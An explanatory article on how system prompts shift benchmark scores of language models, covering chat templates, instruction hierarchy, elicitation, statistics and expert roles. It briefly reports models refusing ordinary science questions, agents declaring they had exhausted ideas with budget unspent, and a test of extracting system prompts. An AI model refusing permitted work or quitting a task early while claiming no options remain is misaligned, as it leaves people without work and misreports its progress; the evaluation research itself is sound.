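# How system prompts affect measured AI capability and comparisons between models

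## System prompts, capability and test scores

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer or evaluator puts before a conversation with a language model. It may give the model a role or describe the task, and developers train their models to treat it as guidance for the rest of the conversation. Researchers measure a model's ability by counting its successes on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks. Changing the system prompt may move the score by several points even though the model is the same. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell how much of it is due to the model and how much to the prompt's wording. Comparing two models is harder still, because a prompt that suits one may suit the other badly.

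### How a chat model receives its instructions

A chat model processes a conversation as one continuous text. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that all language models continue a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), whether or not they have been tuned for conversation. To make a chat model, developers first train a base model on a very large amount of text, then train it further on text laid out as messages. An application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and content. A chat template, the formatting rules that come with the model, joins the list into a single string, with special markers that show where each message starts and whose it is.

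Hugging Face's example of a chat template has a system message asking for a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and a user who asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template combines these into a single string made up of a system marker, the pirate instruction, an end marker, a user marker, the question, another end marker and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues the string with a reply in pirate dialect. In a longer conversation, the string also includes the earlier turns in order.

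The markers differ between models, even between two built on the same base, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong ones make performance drastically worse. Evaluators can easily get this wrong. In lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program for running benchmarks, the evaluator has to switch the template on, according to the program's guide, *Chat Templates*.

The system message gets its authority from training, not from the format. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained these two open-weight models on examples in which messages from different roles conflict, teaching them to follow the system message over the developer's and the developer's over the user's. Models follow this order to different degrees. In tests where a user message tried to extract the system prompt, gpt-oss-120b passed 83% and OpenAI's o4-mini passed 99%. OpenAI's *Inside our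 approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, the company's published account of intended behaviour, which includes this order of authority, as partly a target that its models do not yet fully meet.

A model's obedience to its system prompt can also change without a change in its knowledge. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-Mini further training on conflicting instructions. The rate at which it followed the system message over the user rose from 84% to 95%, while its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, stayed at 83%. Tests of conflicting instructions are only an indirect guide to capability testing, because the system prompt and the question in a capability test don't normally conflict.

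Researchers tend to call an evaluator's standing instructions a system prompt, whichever role they are sent under. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) reserves the "system" role for messages that OpenAI itself adds, so an outside evaluator's instructions are sent as a "developer" message. OpenAI may also insert system messages that the developer cannot see, so an evaluator using the company's interface cannot be sure that their instructions are the first text the model receives. The choice of role can affect the model's behavior. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) found that gpt-oss did not reliably call software tools defined in the developer message. With the definitions in the system message, it called a directory-listing tool on 99% of suitable prompts, compared with 29% with no definitions. Mavrin gives no rate for definitions in the developer message, so the size of the placement effect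 is unknown.

### Why words at the front change the answer

Training fixes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. During a test they stay as they are. What the model computes is the probability of each possible next token, given everything before it. Write x for the joined text, w for the weights and y1, y2 and so on for the tokens of the answer:

P(answer | x; w) = P(y1 | x; w) × P(y2 | x, y1; w) × P(y3 | x, y1, y2; w) × …

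The system prompt is part of x, so it enters every factor, and changing it changes the probabilities even though w stays the same. Each token of the answer also affects the probabilities of later tokens, so early differences can grow. For example, if a prompt leads the model to write out its working, the final answer can build on intermediate results that would otherwise be missing.

A few words in a system prompt can change a model's test scores substantially. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, one line of the system prompt sets the reasoning level. OpenAI measured gpt-oss-120b at 67.1% on GPQA Diamond with "Reasoning: low" and 80.1% at the high setting. On the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the same change raised its score without tools from 50.4% to 92.5%. This case is unusual because OpenAI trained the models to respond to that line by reasoning at greater length, and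 the higher score takes more computation. Models usually have no such dedicated training for a sentence like "You are a chemist", so its effect has to be measured.

### What a model can do and what it does on one run

Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same model with the same prompt may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes capability evaluations as concerned with what AI systems can and cannot do, but a benchmark run records only what a system did on that run.

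*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* makes the distinction exact. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) defines accuracy as the chance of a correct answer on a single attempt, and capability as whether a correct answer lies among the responses the model can give at all. If a model solves a question with probability p on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

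1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

The same paper suggests counting a model as capable once p reaches a threshold between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. That is far too low for multiple-choice tests, since blind guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires a success probability clearly above zero, to rule out lucky guesses, and treats a task as out of reach if 128 attempts bring no success. After 128 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/128, or 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

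An average score can hide whether a model is unable to solve the tasks it fails or solves them only some of the time. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with ten tasks and four attempts at each. If a model solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four, its average is 60%, and more attempts will not help it. Another model might solve nine of the tasks at least once but none of them on all four attempts. If 24 of its 40 attempts succeed, its average is also 60%, but a better prompt could improve its score more than the first model's.

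These definitions don't mention the prompt, although p always describes a model under a particular prompt. Here, a model has a capability if it succeeds well above chance under at least one of the prompts and settings that the evaluator permits. What the evaluator permits needs to be stated, because otherwise a prompt containing the answers would make any model count as capable of anything. The permitted settings include what Carro and colleagues call the operational context, such as the available tools and the limit on computation.

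### Capability elicitation

*Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, defines capability elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training to measure them at a level relevant to the purpose of the test. That level need not be the maximum. A bank choosing a customer-service model wants to know what it does under ordinary conditions, while a government testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks wants to know what a determined user could get it to do.

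Prompting is the cheapest form of elicitation, and it changes nothing except the text. The other forms change more:

- **Tools** let the model run code or search the web; at medium reasoning, gpt-oss-20b scored 72.1% on the 2025 AIME without tools and 90.4% with them.
- **Repeated attempts** raise the chance of at least one success by the formula above, which helps only if something can pick out the good answer.
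- **Agent software** runs the model in a loop, passing it files and the results of its actions.
- **Further training** alters the weights themselves, as when OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on extra biology and cybersecurity material to estimate what a malicious user could achieve.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. That figure covers elicitation techniques in general, so it is not an estimate of how much a good prompt helps.

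The forms are hard to separate in practice. OpenAI published a score of 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether models can fix real software faults, but the model scored 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Mavrin blames the agent software, which lacked the tools the model had learned to use and converted its messages into a different format. The logs partly support this, as the model called one undefined editing tool 860 times. But Mavrin used the repaired software to reproduce OpenAI's published results for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, and extrapolated the explanation to the larger model. Whatever caused the gap, a study that changed the system prompt and the agent software together could not show which one had changed the score.

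### Notation and a worked example

Let S(m, p) be the score of model m under prompt p, with all other conditions held the same. Let p0 be a default or plain prompt, chosen without any search for a better one (no prompt is neutral, so p0 is itself a choice). Let p* be the prompt that came out of a stated search. Then S(m, p0) is the unelicited score, S(m, p*) is the elicited score, and the elicitation gap is

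G(m) = S(m, p*) − S(m, p0).

Evaluators need to report how they searched for prompts, because the gap depends on that search. An evaluator who tried three prompts may report a very different elicited score for the same model than one who tried three hundred.

Suppose an evaluator tries twenty system prompts on a tuning set, then runs the best one and the plain prompt on an evaluation set of 200 new questions. The model answers 120 correctly with the plain prompt and 132 with the chosen one, so S(m, p0) is 60%, S(m, p*) is 66%, and the elicitation gap is 6 percentage points. Relative to the starting score, the same change is a 10 percent increase, which sounds larger. The gap can be negative if the chosen prompt did best on the tuning set by luck.

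### Chance and rankings

Six points may or may not be more than noise. The standard error measures how far a score would typically stray if the evaluator drew another set of questions of the same kind. For a score s, written as a fraction, on n independent questions with one attempt each, it is

√(s(1 − s)/n).

A score of 60% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or about 4.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, here from about 50% to 70%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. For gpt-oss-20b's score of 60.4% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points and an interval from 56.1% to 64.7%. Mavrin resampled the actual results a thousand times and reports nearly the same interval, from 56.2% to 64.8%.

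In the worked example, each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. If the two runs had used different questions, the standard error of the gap would be 4.8 points, and a 6-point gap could easily be due to chance. Because both runs used the same 200 questions, the evaluator can count only the questions whose result changed. If 24 went from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong, the standard error of the gap is about 3.0 points, and 6 points is about the smallest gap researchers conventionally accept as real.

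The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report this kind of uncertainty with every result. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the American standards agency, tested 22 models on three benchmarks and used a statistical model that also estimates how hard each question is. For comparing prompts, the simple formula's larger omission is the choice of prompt. It accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn, so a score with a tiny standard error may still change a lot if the prompt is reworded.

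For comparisons among many models, researchers often care about order more than about scores, and they measure agreement between two orderings with a rank correlation. It is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Spearman's version, for n models without ties, is

1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five models that rank A, B, C, D, E under one prompt and B, A, C, E, D under another. Four of them move by one place, so Σd² = 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's version counts pairs instead: eight of the ten pairs keep their order and two swap, which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Both numbers look like fair agreement, yet the model in first place has changed, and first place is often all that a buyer or a headline takes from a ranking.

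### The benchmarks that recur

Three benchmarks supply much of the evidence on prompts. The last column applies the formula above to a score of 80%.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Standard error at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | About 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options each | 0.4 points |
| GPQA | 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry; the harder Diamond subset has 198 | 2.8 points (Diamond) |
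| GSM8K | School arithmetic word problems, 1,319 of them in the test portion | 1.1 points |

A two-point prompt effect would stand out on MMLU-Pro but could easily be hidden by noise on GPQA Diamond. GSM8K has a different weakness, which is that strong models have answered nearly all of its questions correctly for some time. A prompt can add at most three points to a score of 97%, so prompt effects on GSM8K come mostly from older or smaller models.

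## What an eliciting system prompt contains

A model can lose points on a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. It may misread the question, refuse to answer, stop halfway, or give the right answer in a form the scoring program cannot read. Most of an eliciting system prompt is meant to prevent these failures. The role and the claim of expertise are meant to improve the answer itself, but the evidence that they do so is much weaker.

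It helps to split the score into factors. Let a be the share of questions on which the model finishes an attempt, f the share of those attempts that the scorer can read, and c the share of readable answers that are correct. Then

S(m, p) = a × f × c.

Suppose a model is given 200 questions, finishes 190, gives 160 readable answers and gets 128 of them right. Its score is 64%, although 80% of its readable answers are correct. If a line in the system prompt about the answer format makes all 190 answers readable, and the extra answers are right equally often, the score rises to 76% with no improvement in the model's knowledge. A misread question is harder to detect because it lowers the share of readable answers that are correct, just as ignorance does, and someone has to read the answers to tell which was the cause.

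| Part of the prompt | What it should change | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Vocabulary, tone, level of detail | An answer written for the wrong reader |
| Claim of expertise | Choice of method, correctness | A superficial or overcautious answer |
| Context | Assumptions about the reader, the purpose and the tools | Refusal, or reliance on a tool that is missing |
| Task instructions and scoring rules | What counts as a complete answer, and when to guess | A misread task, or a blank |
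| Answer format | The shape of the final answer | An unparsable answer |
| Effort and budget | How much work comes before the answer | Early stopping, unchecked slips |

### Roles and claims of expertise

"You are a chemist" assigns a model a role, while "You are a leading authority on reaction kinetics" also claims expertise. The argument for claiming expertise is that a model continues text consistently with what came before, and text by experts contains more correct answers than text by beginners. Google's *Prompting best practices* similarly defines a persona as the expertise the user wants the AI to draw from.

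Anthropic now makes weaker claims about role prompting than it used to. An older guide, *System prompts*, called it the most powerful use of a system prompt and said it could significantly boost performance in work such as legal analysis. The current guide, *Prompting best practices*, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2. It still recommends a role and says that even one sentence makes a difference, but it describes only changes in behaviour and tone and doesn't mention accuracy.

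OpenAI also recommends roles and, in *Prompting*, puts them in the system message. Its *Prompt engineering*, updated for GPT-6.2 Astra, starts the developer message with the assistant's "identity", meaning its purpose, style and high-level goals. In the *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, OpenAI allows one or two sentences for the role in its template and warns that a personality is no substitute for clear goals and success criteria.

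Google's *Prompt design strategies* treats only the objective and the instructions as essential, so the persona is optional. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model will sometimes ignore other instructions to stay in an assigned persona. A role such as "a curt examiner" could therefore lower the model's score if it led the model to leave out its working.

This advice is for people who build applications, and it comes without test scores. But Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* reports that researchers at the business school tried expert roles on six models and found no consistent gain in accuracy.

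A prompt that includes a role can score well even if the role did not help. Kulin, Zhuravlev and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic to Modular*, divided prompts into role, context, tasks and output format, and used a program to improve the weak parts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.689 with the plain starting prompts to 0.819 with the improved ones on GPT-3.5-Turbo, and from 0.707 to 0.828 on GPT-4o-mini. These averages are for whole prompts, so they do not isolate the role's contribution. A role in this scheme may also be "classifier" or "summarizer", which describes the task and claims no expertise. The prompts contained the question itself, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the system prompt either. Both models are also several generations old.

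### Context

AI developers use "context" to mean two things. Anthropic mostly means the situation behind a request. It compares the model to a brilliant new employee who does not know how the firm works, and advises giving the reason for an instruction. In its example, a bare ban on ellipses works less well than an explanation that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce them. OpenAI and Google mostly mean reference material. OpenAI's examples include private data that was not in the model's training, and it recommends placing such material near the end of the prompt because it may differ from one request to the next. The distinction matters for capability tests because reference material can easily contain an answer, which a description of the situation rarely does.

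A description of the situation can correct a model's false assumptions. Without it, a model may plan a calculation that needs a calculator it doesn't have, or leave out the technical part of an answer because it takes the reader for a beginner. Context may also prevent refusals, which are frequent enough to affect published scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, saw Claude Fable 5 fall back to an older model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. It also reports that Vals AI, another tester, published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

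These figures do not show how many of the refusals a sentence about the purpose would have prevented. Such a sentence might prevent none if a separate safety filter decides what to refuse. The stated purpose should also be true, because an evaluator who invents one is measuring how the model responds to a false one.

### Task instructions and scoring rules

Clear instructions help most when the request is vague. In *Less Back-and-Forth*, Ghosh (2026) rewrote short user messages such as "Plan a vacation in Europe" using a checklist of role or rules, context and answer format. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the average rating rose from 5.67 to 7.50 out of 8. The largest gain, from 4.67 to 7.83, was in coding, where the original message was "Generate code for user input." The study was small, with one person running and rating each model, and Ghosh did not test the three parts of the checklist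 separately. The task in a benchmark question is normally far better specified than "Plan a vacation in Europe", so an evaluator should expect a smaller gain.

Benchmarks often leave out the scoring rule, though. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs λ points and a blank earns nothing. Answering then pays whenever the model's chance of being right is above

λ/(1 + λ).

Guessing is always worthwhile if wrong answers carry no penalty, but if each one loses a third of a point, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 25%. A blind guess among four options therefore breaks even. Two models with the same knowledge can get different scores if one guesses when unsure and the other declines to answer. Telling both models the scoring rule removes this difference.

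Instructions can also make a model perform worse. Google's example for Gemini 3 is a question about a company's profit followed by "Do not infer." The model may apply this instruction so broadly that it fails at basic arithmetic or does not combine facts from different parts of a document. Google recommends telling the model to calculate and deduce from the supplied text and not to use outside information.

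### Answer format

The largest prompt effects can come from the scoring program. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark. In one condition, they showed the model a single worked example, then searched its reply for a number after four hash signs, the marker used in the benchmark's own solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 3.0% in this condition, and 86.9% when they instead asked it to return its final answer as a single number.

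Pushkin and colleagues also tried an instruction to use the expected format. It raised the score from 3.0% to 83.3% under the hash-sign rule, but lowered it from 86.9% to 83.4% under the more forgiving way of reading answers. They suggest that complying with a format can interfere with a model's reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score, however, rose slightly under the forgiving method, from 78.0% to 79.6%.

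Stronger models depend less on the prompt's instructions. *PRIME* (2026) tested the effect of removing parts of an optimised prompt for algorithmic reasoning tasks. Leaving out the format specification lowered performance by 4.6 percentage points on a model with 8 billion parameters, 2.2 points on one with 30 billion and 0.7 points on one with 120 billion, mainly because of unreadable answers. Evaluators can sometimes avoid this problem with a feature such as Anthropic's "structured outputs", which constrains a reply to a given layout without relying on the model to follow an instruction.

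### Effort, budgets and early stopping

An evaluator can ask for effort in words or, on many current models, set it as a parameter. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, this parameter affects the length of the reasoning, how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it gets before checking in with the user, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. If an evaluator leaves the parameter at its default, the results partly reflect that setting.

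Prompt wording is more useful for preventing early stopping. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that when the user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. In an automated test nobody replies, so the run ends with the task unfinished. OpenAI suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and continue. Anthropic describes a similar problem in some Claude models, which track the space left in their context window (the amount of text they can process at once) and may wrap up their work as they approach the limit. If the agent software automatically shortens old material, Anthropic advises saying so in the prompt so that the model doesn't stop early unnecessarily.

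Some experimental evidence supports asking a model to check its answer. In *PRIME*'s experiments, removing the verification procedure from the prompt lowered scores by 24.9, 15.7 and 8.1 points on the three model sizes, far more than removing the format specification did. Anthropic recommends such requests for most of its models, especially in coding and mathematics. The exception is Claude Opus 5, which checks its work without being asked and may do so excessively if told to.

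Google says that threatening a model with terrible consequences sometimes helped with the first generation of models, but no longer improves performance and in many cases makes it worse.

Experiments from June 2026 tested instructions about effort on long tasks, and varied the prompt separately from the agent software. The agent, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems that matched a judge's hidden preferences. It could learn those preferences only by having poems scored, up to a fixed limit of, for example, 1,000 poems. The researchers ran the task with five judges.

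The researchers tried two notes in the prompt. One told the agent that the task was learnable, that near-perfect results were possible and that a score around 4 was far from the best. The other gave general advice on searching, such as comparing high- and low-scoring examples. The first note by itself raised the final result from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalised scale, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the agent and a budget of 1,000 scores. In longer runs with Opus 4.6, agents that received both notes used no more scores than the others, but they used about 1.3 times as many tokens and made more progress per score. The researchers published the wording of the notes but not whether they were in the system prompt or the user's message.

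The software changes, which the researchers mostly tested together with both notes, had mixed results:

- **An order to work harder** after every submission led to runs in which the agent declared that it had exhausted its ideas. This happened in 13 of 15 runs, with more than half the budget unspent on average.
- **A gate** that withheld the final evaluation until the agent had spent 95% of its budget made agents waste scores in large batches.
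- **A handoff** replaced the agent at each submission with a fresh copy, which received its predecessor's summary and files. This was among the most effective changes.
- **Frequent compaction**, which shortened the agent's history every 40,000 tokens, also worked well.

The handoff and the notes together roughly doubled the result at every budget. This is the study's main finding, but it can't be attributed to the prompt alone because it includes the handoff. The GPT-5.5 result does isolate the prompt. The researchers also tried a long addition to the system prompt that urged the agent to really try, and it brought no improvement, whereas information about how much better the agent could do helped. An open-ended search leaves far more room for extra effort than a test question with one right answer, so a threefold gain is unlikely on a chemistry exam.

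### "Think step by step" and models that already reason

The phrase "Let's think step by step" became popular because older models tended to state an answer at once instead of writing out their working. Researchers call asking for the working chain-of-thought prompting. Newer reasoning models are trained to write it out without being asked, usually in a separate passage before the answer.

Pushkin and colleagues caught part of this transition. They compared plain questions with questions where the phrase stood at the start of the model's own reply:

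| Model | Plain question | With "Let's think step by step" | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general purpose) | 67.3% | 81.4% | 14.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (general purpose, stronger at reasoning) | 88.6% | 90.9% | 2.3 points |
| Mathstral-7B (trained for mathematics) | 83.8% | 86.1% | 2.3 points |

Llama often began with a wrong answer and then justified it, a fault the phrase could correct, while the other two models already wrote out their steps. All three are small, old models, so the study is better evidence for the direction of change than for how models in use today behave. Evaluators cannot repeat the method exactly on recent Claude models, because Anthropic has not let users write the start of the model's reply since the 4.6 generation.

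The main evidence on whether "think step by step" helps current reasoning models is their developers' advice. The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* reports that OpenAI told users of its o-series, its first family of reasoning models, to avoid the phrase. Google suggests dropping step-by-step instructions when the model's thinking mode is on, and comparing the results. Anthropic still recommends asking for step-by-step reasoning when thinking is off. On Claude Fable 5.2, thinking is always on, and the model might decline a prompt that asks it to write out its reasoning, so the phrase could cause a refusal on a question the model would otherwise answer correctly.

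General encouragement to think may be harmless or slightly useful. Anthropic says "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a plan written by hand. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) found that telling recent models to "think hard" gave more consistent results than letting them decide, but it gives no scores. The effect also depends on the task. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning, cites an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which chain-of-thought prompting brought large gains mainly on tasks that need several steps, such as manipulating symbols. On some other tasks, it lowered accuracy because it led models to overcomplicate the problem.

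Adding "think step by step" probably does little for a model that already reasons, and raising the effort setting is more likely to improve its score. A higher reasoning level raised gpt-oss-120b's AIME score by about three times as many points as the phrase added to Llama's GSM8K score.

### A system prompt for a chemistry question

Consider a question from physical chemistry. The rate constant of an isomerisation, a reaction in which a molecule rearranges itself, is 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ per second at 300 K and 1.6 × 10⁻³ per second at 320 K. What is the enthalpy of activation in kJ/mol? The Eyring equation, which relates the speed of a reaction to temperature, gives

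ΔH‡ = R × ln[(k₂/T₂)/(k₁/T₁)] / (1/T₁ − 1/T₂) = 80.4 kJ/mol,

where R is the gas constant, k₁ and k₂ are the two rate constants, and T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures. The better-known Arrhenius equation does not divide the rate constants by temperature. It gives the activation energy, a closely related quantity, as 83.0 kJ/mol. A model that answers 83.0 may have misread the question or may not know the difference.

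The evaluator starts from an empty system prompt and adds one line at a time.

| Line added | What it is for | What to compare with and without it |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a physical chemist." | A technical answer at the right level | Share of readable answers that are correct |
| "You specialise in reaction kinetics." | Choice of the right method | The same share, also against an irrelevant specialism of equal length |
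| "The questions come from a graduate course. You have no calculator or reference books." | Correct assumptions about purpose and resources | Refusals and attempts to use missing tools |
| "Give exactly the quantity asked for. Values within 1% of the reference count as correct. A blank counts as wrong." | Careful reading, and an answer even when unsure | Answers for the wrong quantity, and blanks |
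| "Before you finish, check the units and confirm that you have answered the question." | Fewer slips and unfinished attempts | Arithmetic errors, unfinished attempts and tokens used |
| "End with ANSWER: and the number alone, in the units requested." | An answer the program can read | Unreadable answers |

The 1% tolerance rejects 83.0. The line about resources has to match the test, and would be false in a run with a calculator. If the test covers all of chemistry, the second line should name chemistry in general, because a specialism chosen to fit each question would reveal to the model which branch the question belongs to.

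To test whether any of these lines works, the evaluator needs to run the same large set of questions under each prompt, and repeat the runs to see how much the score varies between identical runs, as Google's *Vertex AI Gemini prompting strategies* recommends. The counts in the last column are often more informative than the score. On 200 questions, a fall in unreadable answers from 30 to 2 is clearly a real effect, while a gain of two correct answers could easily be luck. The counts also show which line caused an improvement. For example, a role line that raises the score only by reducing refusals has not made the model better at chemistry.

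Including or omitting each of six lines gives 64 possible prompts. A smaller design tests only the full prompt and six versions that each lack one line, but it can miss the effect of a line when another line serves the same purpose. *The Brittle Compass* (2026) reports an example from a task of classifying Slovak media coverage of migration. On a measure that runs from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, scored 0.77 with the full prompt, 0.75 without the task description, and 0.22 with the barest variant, which removed other material as well. Removing the description alone had little effect, apparently because the rest of the prompt also indicated what the task was. In the chemistry prompt, the scoring line and the checking line both encourage the model to answer the exact question, so the evaluator should also test a version without either.

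Placement can also change the result. Gemini 3 may drop formatting rules and prohibitions that come too early in a complex prompt, and Google recommends putting them last, so the format line is last in the list. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI's interface places text from the "instructions" field after the input, so an evaluator who wants the prompt before the questions has to send it as a developer message. Where developers' advice conflicts, one wording may not suit every model in a comparison.

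### Eliciting ability and supplying it

Some additions raise a score by giving the model part of the solution. The reminder "Remember that the enthalpy of activation differs from the activation energy" would probably help on the question above, but the evaluator could write it only by knowing where models go wrong on that question. The instruction "Give exactly the quantity asked for", by contrast, applies to every question and contains no chemistry.

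The claim that the score has to support gives a workable test for what context a prompt may include. Context is legitimate if the users in that claim would have it when they asked and could have supplied it without knowing the answer. A hint is not legitimate if it contains the answer or if someone could choose it only by solving the question first. The AI Security Institute applies a similar idea to malicious users, who differ in prompting skill, knowledge of the field and computing resources. A prompt that only a specialist could write measures what a specialist can get from the model, so it would be a mistake to report the score as the danger from a novice.

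Whether a system prompt should include reference text depends on what the test is meant to measure. In an example from Google's Gemini API guide, *Prompt design strategies*, a model asked about a slowly blinking yellow light on a router gives generic advice, but it gives the specific remedy when the prompt includes the router's troubleshooting text. A support company owns that text and should include it when testing a model. In a test of what the model knows about routers, however, the text contains the answer, so the test measures reading instead of knowledge.

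A formula sheet is harder to judge. If it lists thirty equations from physical chemistry, including the Eyring equation, the model still has to recognise which one applies, rearrange it and calculate. The sheet is ordinary context if the claim is that the model can help a chemist who has a textbook, but it supplies part of what the test should measure if the claim is that the model knows graduate chemistry. A sheet with only the Eyring equation is worse under both claims, because choosing the equation is a large part of the problem. The best course is to run the test with and without the long sheet and report both scores. A much higher score with the sheet would suggest that the model can apply the equations but does not reliably recall them.

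Researchers often include worked solutions to similar problems, although these look more like unfair help. Pushkin and colleagues drew theirs at random from the training portion of GSM8K rather than matching them to test questions. The examples lowered Mathstral's score from 83.8% to at most 74.2%, but raised Llama's from 67.3% to as much as 80.3%. Such examples mostly show a model what an answer should look like, and Llama gained about as much from "Let's think step by step", which contains no mathematics.

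It would be different if the evaluator put the isomerisation problem in the prompt with other numbers and a full solution, because the model would then only have to replace four values. Success would show that it can follow a template. A solved problem about chemical equilibrium would demonstrate the same layout and care with units without giving away the method. Other problems fall between these two because they share some steps with the test question, and the evaluator then has to ask what is left for the model to do. If choosing the method is part of the ability being measured, the example must not reveal the method. If the claim concerns a student who has the textbook's solved problems open, a similar example is fair as long as the student could find it without already knowing how to solve the question.

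## Whether expert roles improve accuracy

The argument for putting "You are a chemist" in front of a chemistry exam runs as follows:

1. In the text that a model learned from, experts are right about their own subject more often than other people are.
2. A role makes the model more likely to write as a person in that role would.
3. So a model in an expert role answers more questions correctly.

An expert role can improve accuracy only if the model would otherwise answer less expertly than it could. Developers already train chat models to give correct answers, so the models may already be doing what the role tells them to do. A model given the role may also copy the technical vocabulary and confident tone of expert writing without becoming more accurate, because these are easier to imitate than correctness.

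Researchers have tested four predictions that should hold if the argument is sound. Models should score higher with an expert role than with no role, and higher on chemistry questions with a chemist role than with a historian role. A role that implies ignorance should lower the score, and one with no bearing on the task, such as a name, should leave it unchanged.

### Expert roles compared with no role

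Several early papers reported gains from roles, but many had weak designs. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used roles to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, and some had no condition without a role, as in an experiment by Salewski and colleagues (2023). This matters because a model told it is an expert in the right field may beat one told it is an expert in the wrong field, while both do worse than a model given no role.

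*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) tested 162 roles, covering eight fields of expertise and six kinds of personal relationship, in the system prompts of models from four families, using 2,410 factual questions. The roles did not improve accuracy over a prompt without one. Using the best role for each question did raise accuracy, but methods for predicting that role in advance often did no better than picking at random.

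The gain from picking the best role after seeing which answers were correct is weaker evidence for roles than it looks, because testing 162 roles gives the model 162 attempts at each question. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly under every role. If the attempts are independent, at least one will succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁶², or about 80%, even though no role is better than any other.

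Luz de Araujo and colleagues got a slightly more favourable result in their own experiment. They tested nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The role came directly before the task. In the notation S(m, p) for the score of model m under prompt p, their first metric, expertise advantage, is

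S(m, expert role) − S(m, no role).

One standard requires only that an expert role not reduce accuracy, since a good model should not need to be told that it is an expert. The models met this standard on 78% to 100% of tasks, but most of these results were ties between accuracy with and without the role. Averaged over all models and tasks, a plain role such as "You are an expert in math" had a small positive effect that was not statistically significant.

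The best result came from Llama-3.1-70B, which improved on ten of the 27 tasks and got worse on none when each question had its own expert role. Gemma-2-27B, with even more specialised roles, got worse on six tasks and better on three. At the study's significance threshold, chance alone would produce one or two apparent effects in 27 tasks.

The Wharton study *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 300 MMLU-Pro questions in engineering, law and chemistry. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt, for a total of 4,950 runs per model and prompt on GPQA Diamond and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro. The expert prompts told the model it was a world-class expert in a field, with deep knowledge of all areas of that field.

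No expert role reliably improved any model's score on GPQA Diamond. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert role, and scores were significantly below the baseline in nine comparisons. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained from five expert roles. The engineering role, for instance, raised its MMLU-Pro score by 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 14.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain, so Basil and colleagues suspect that the effect is peculiar to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

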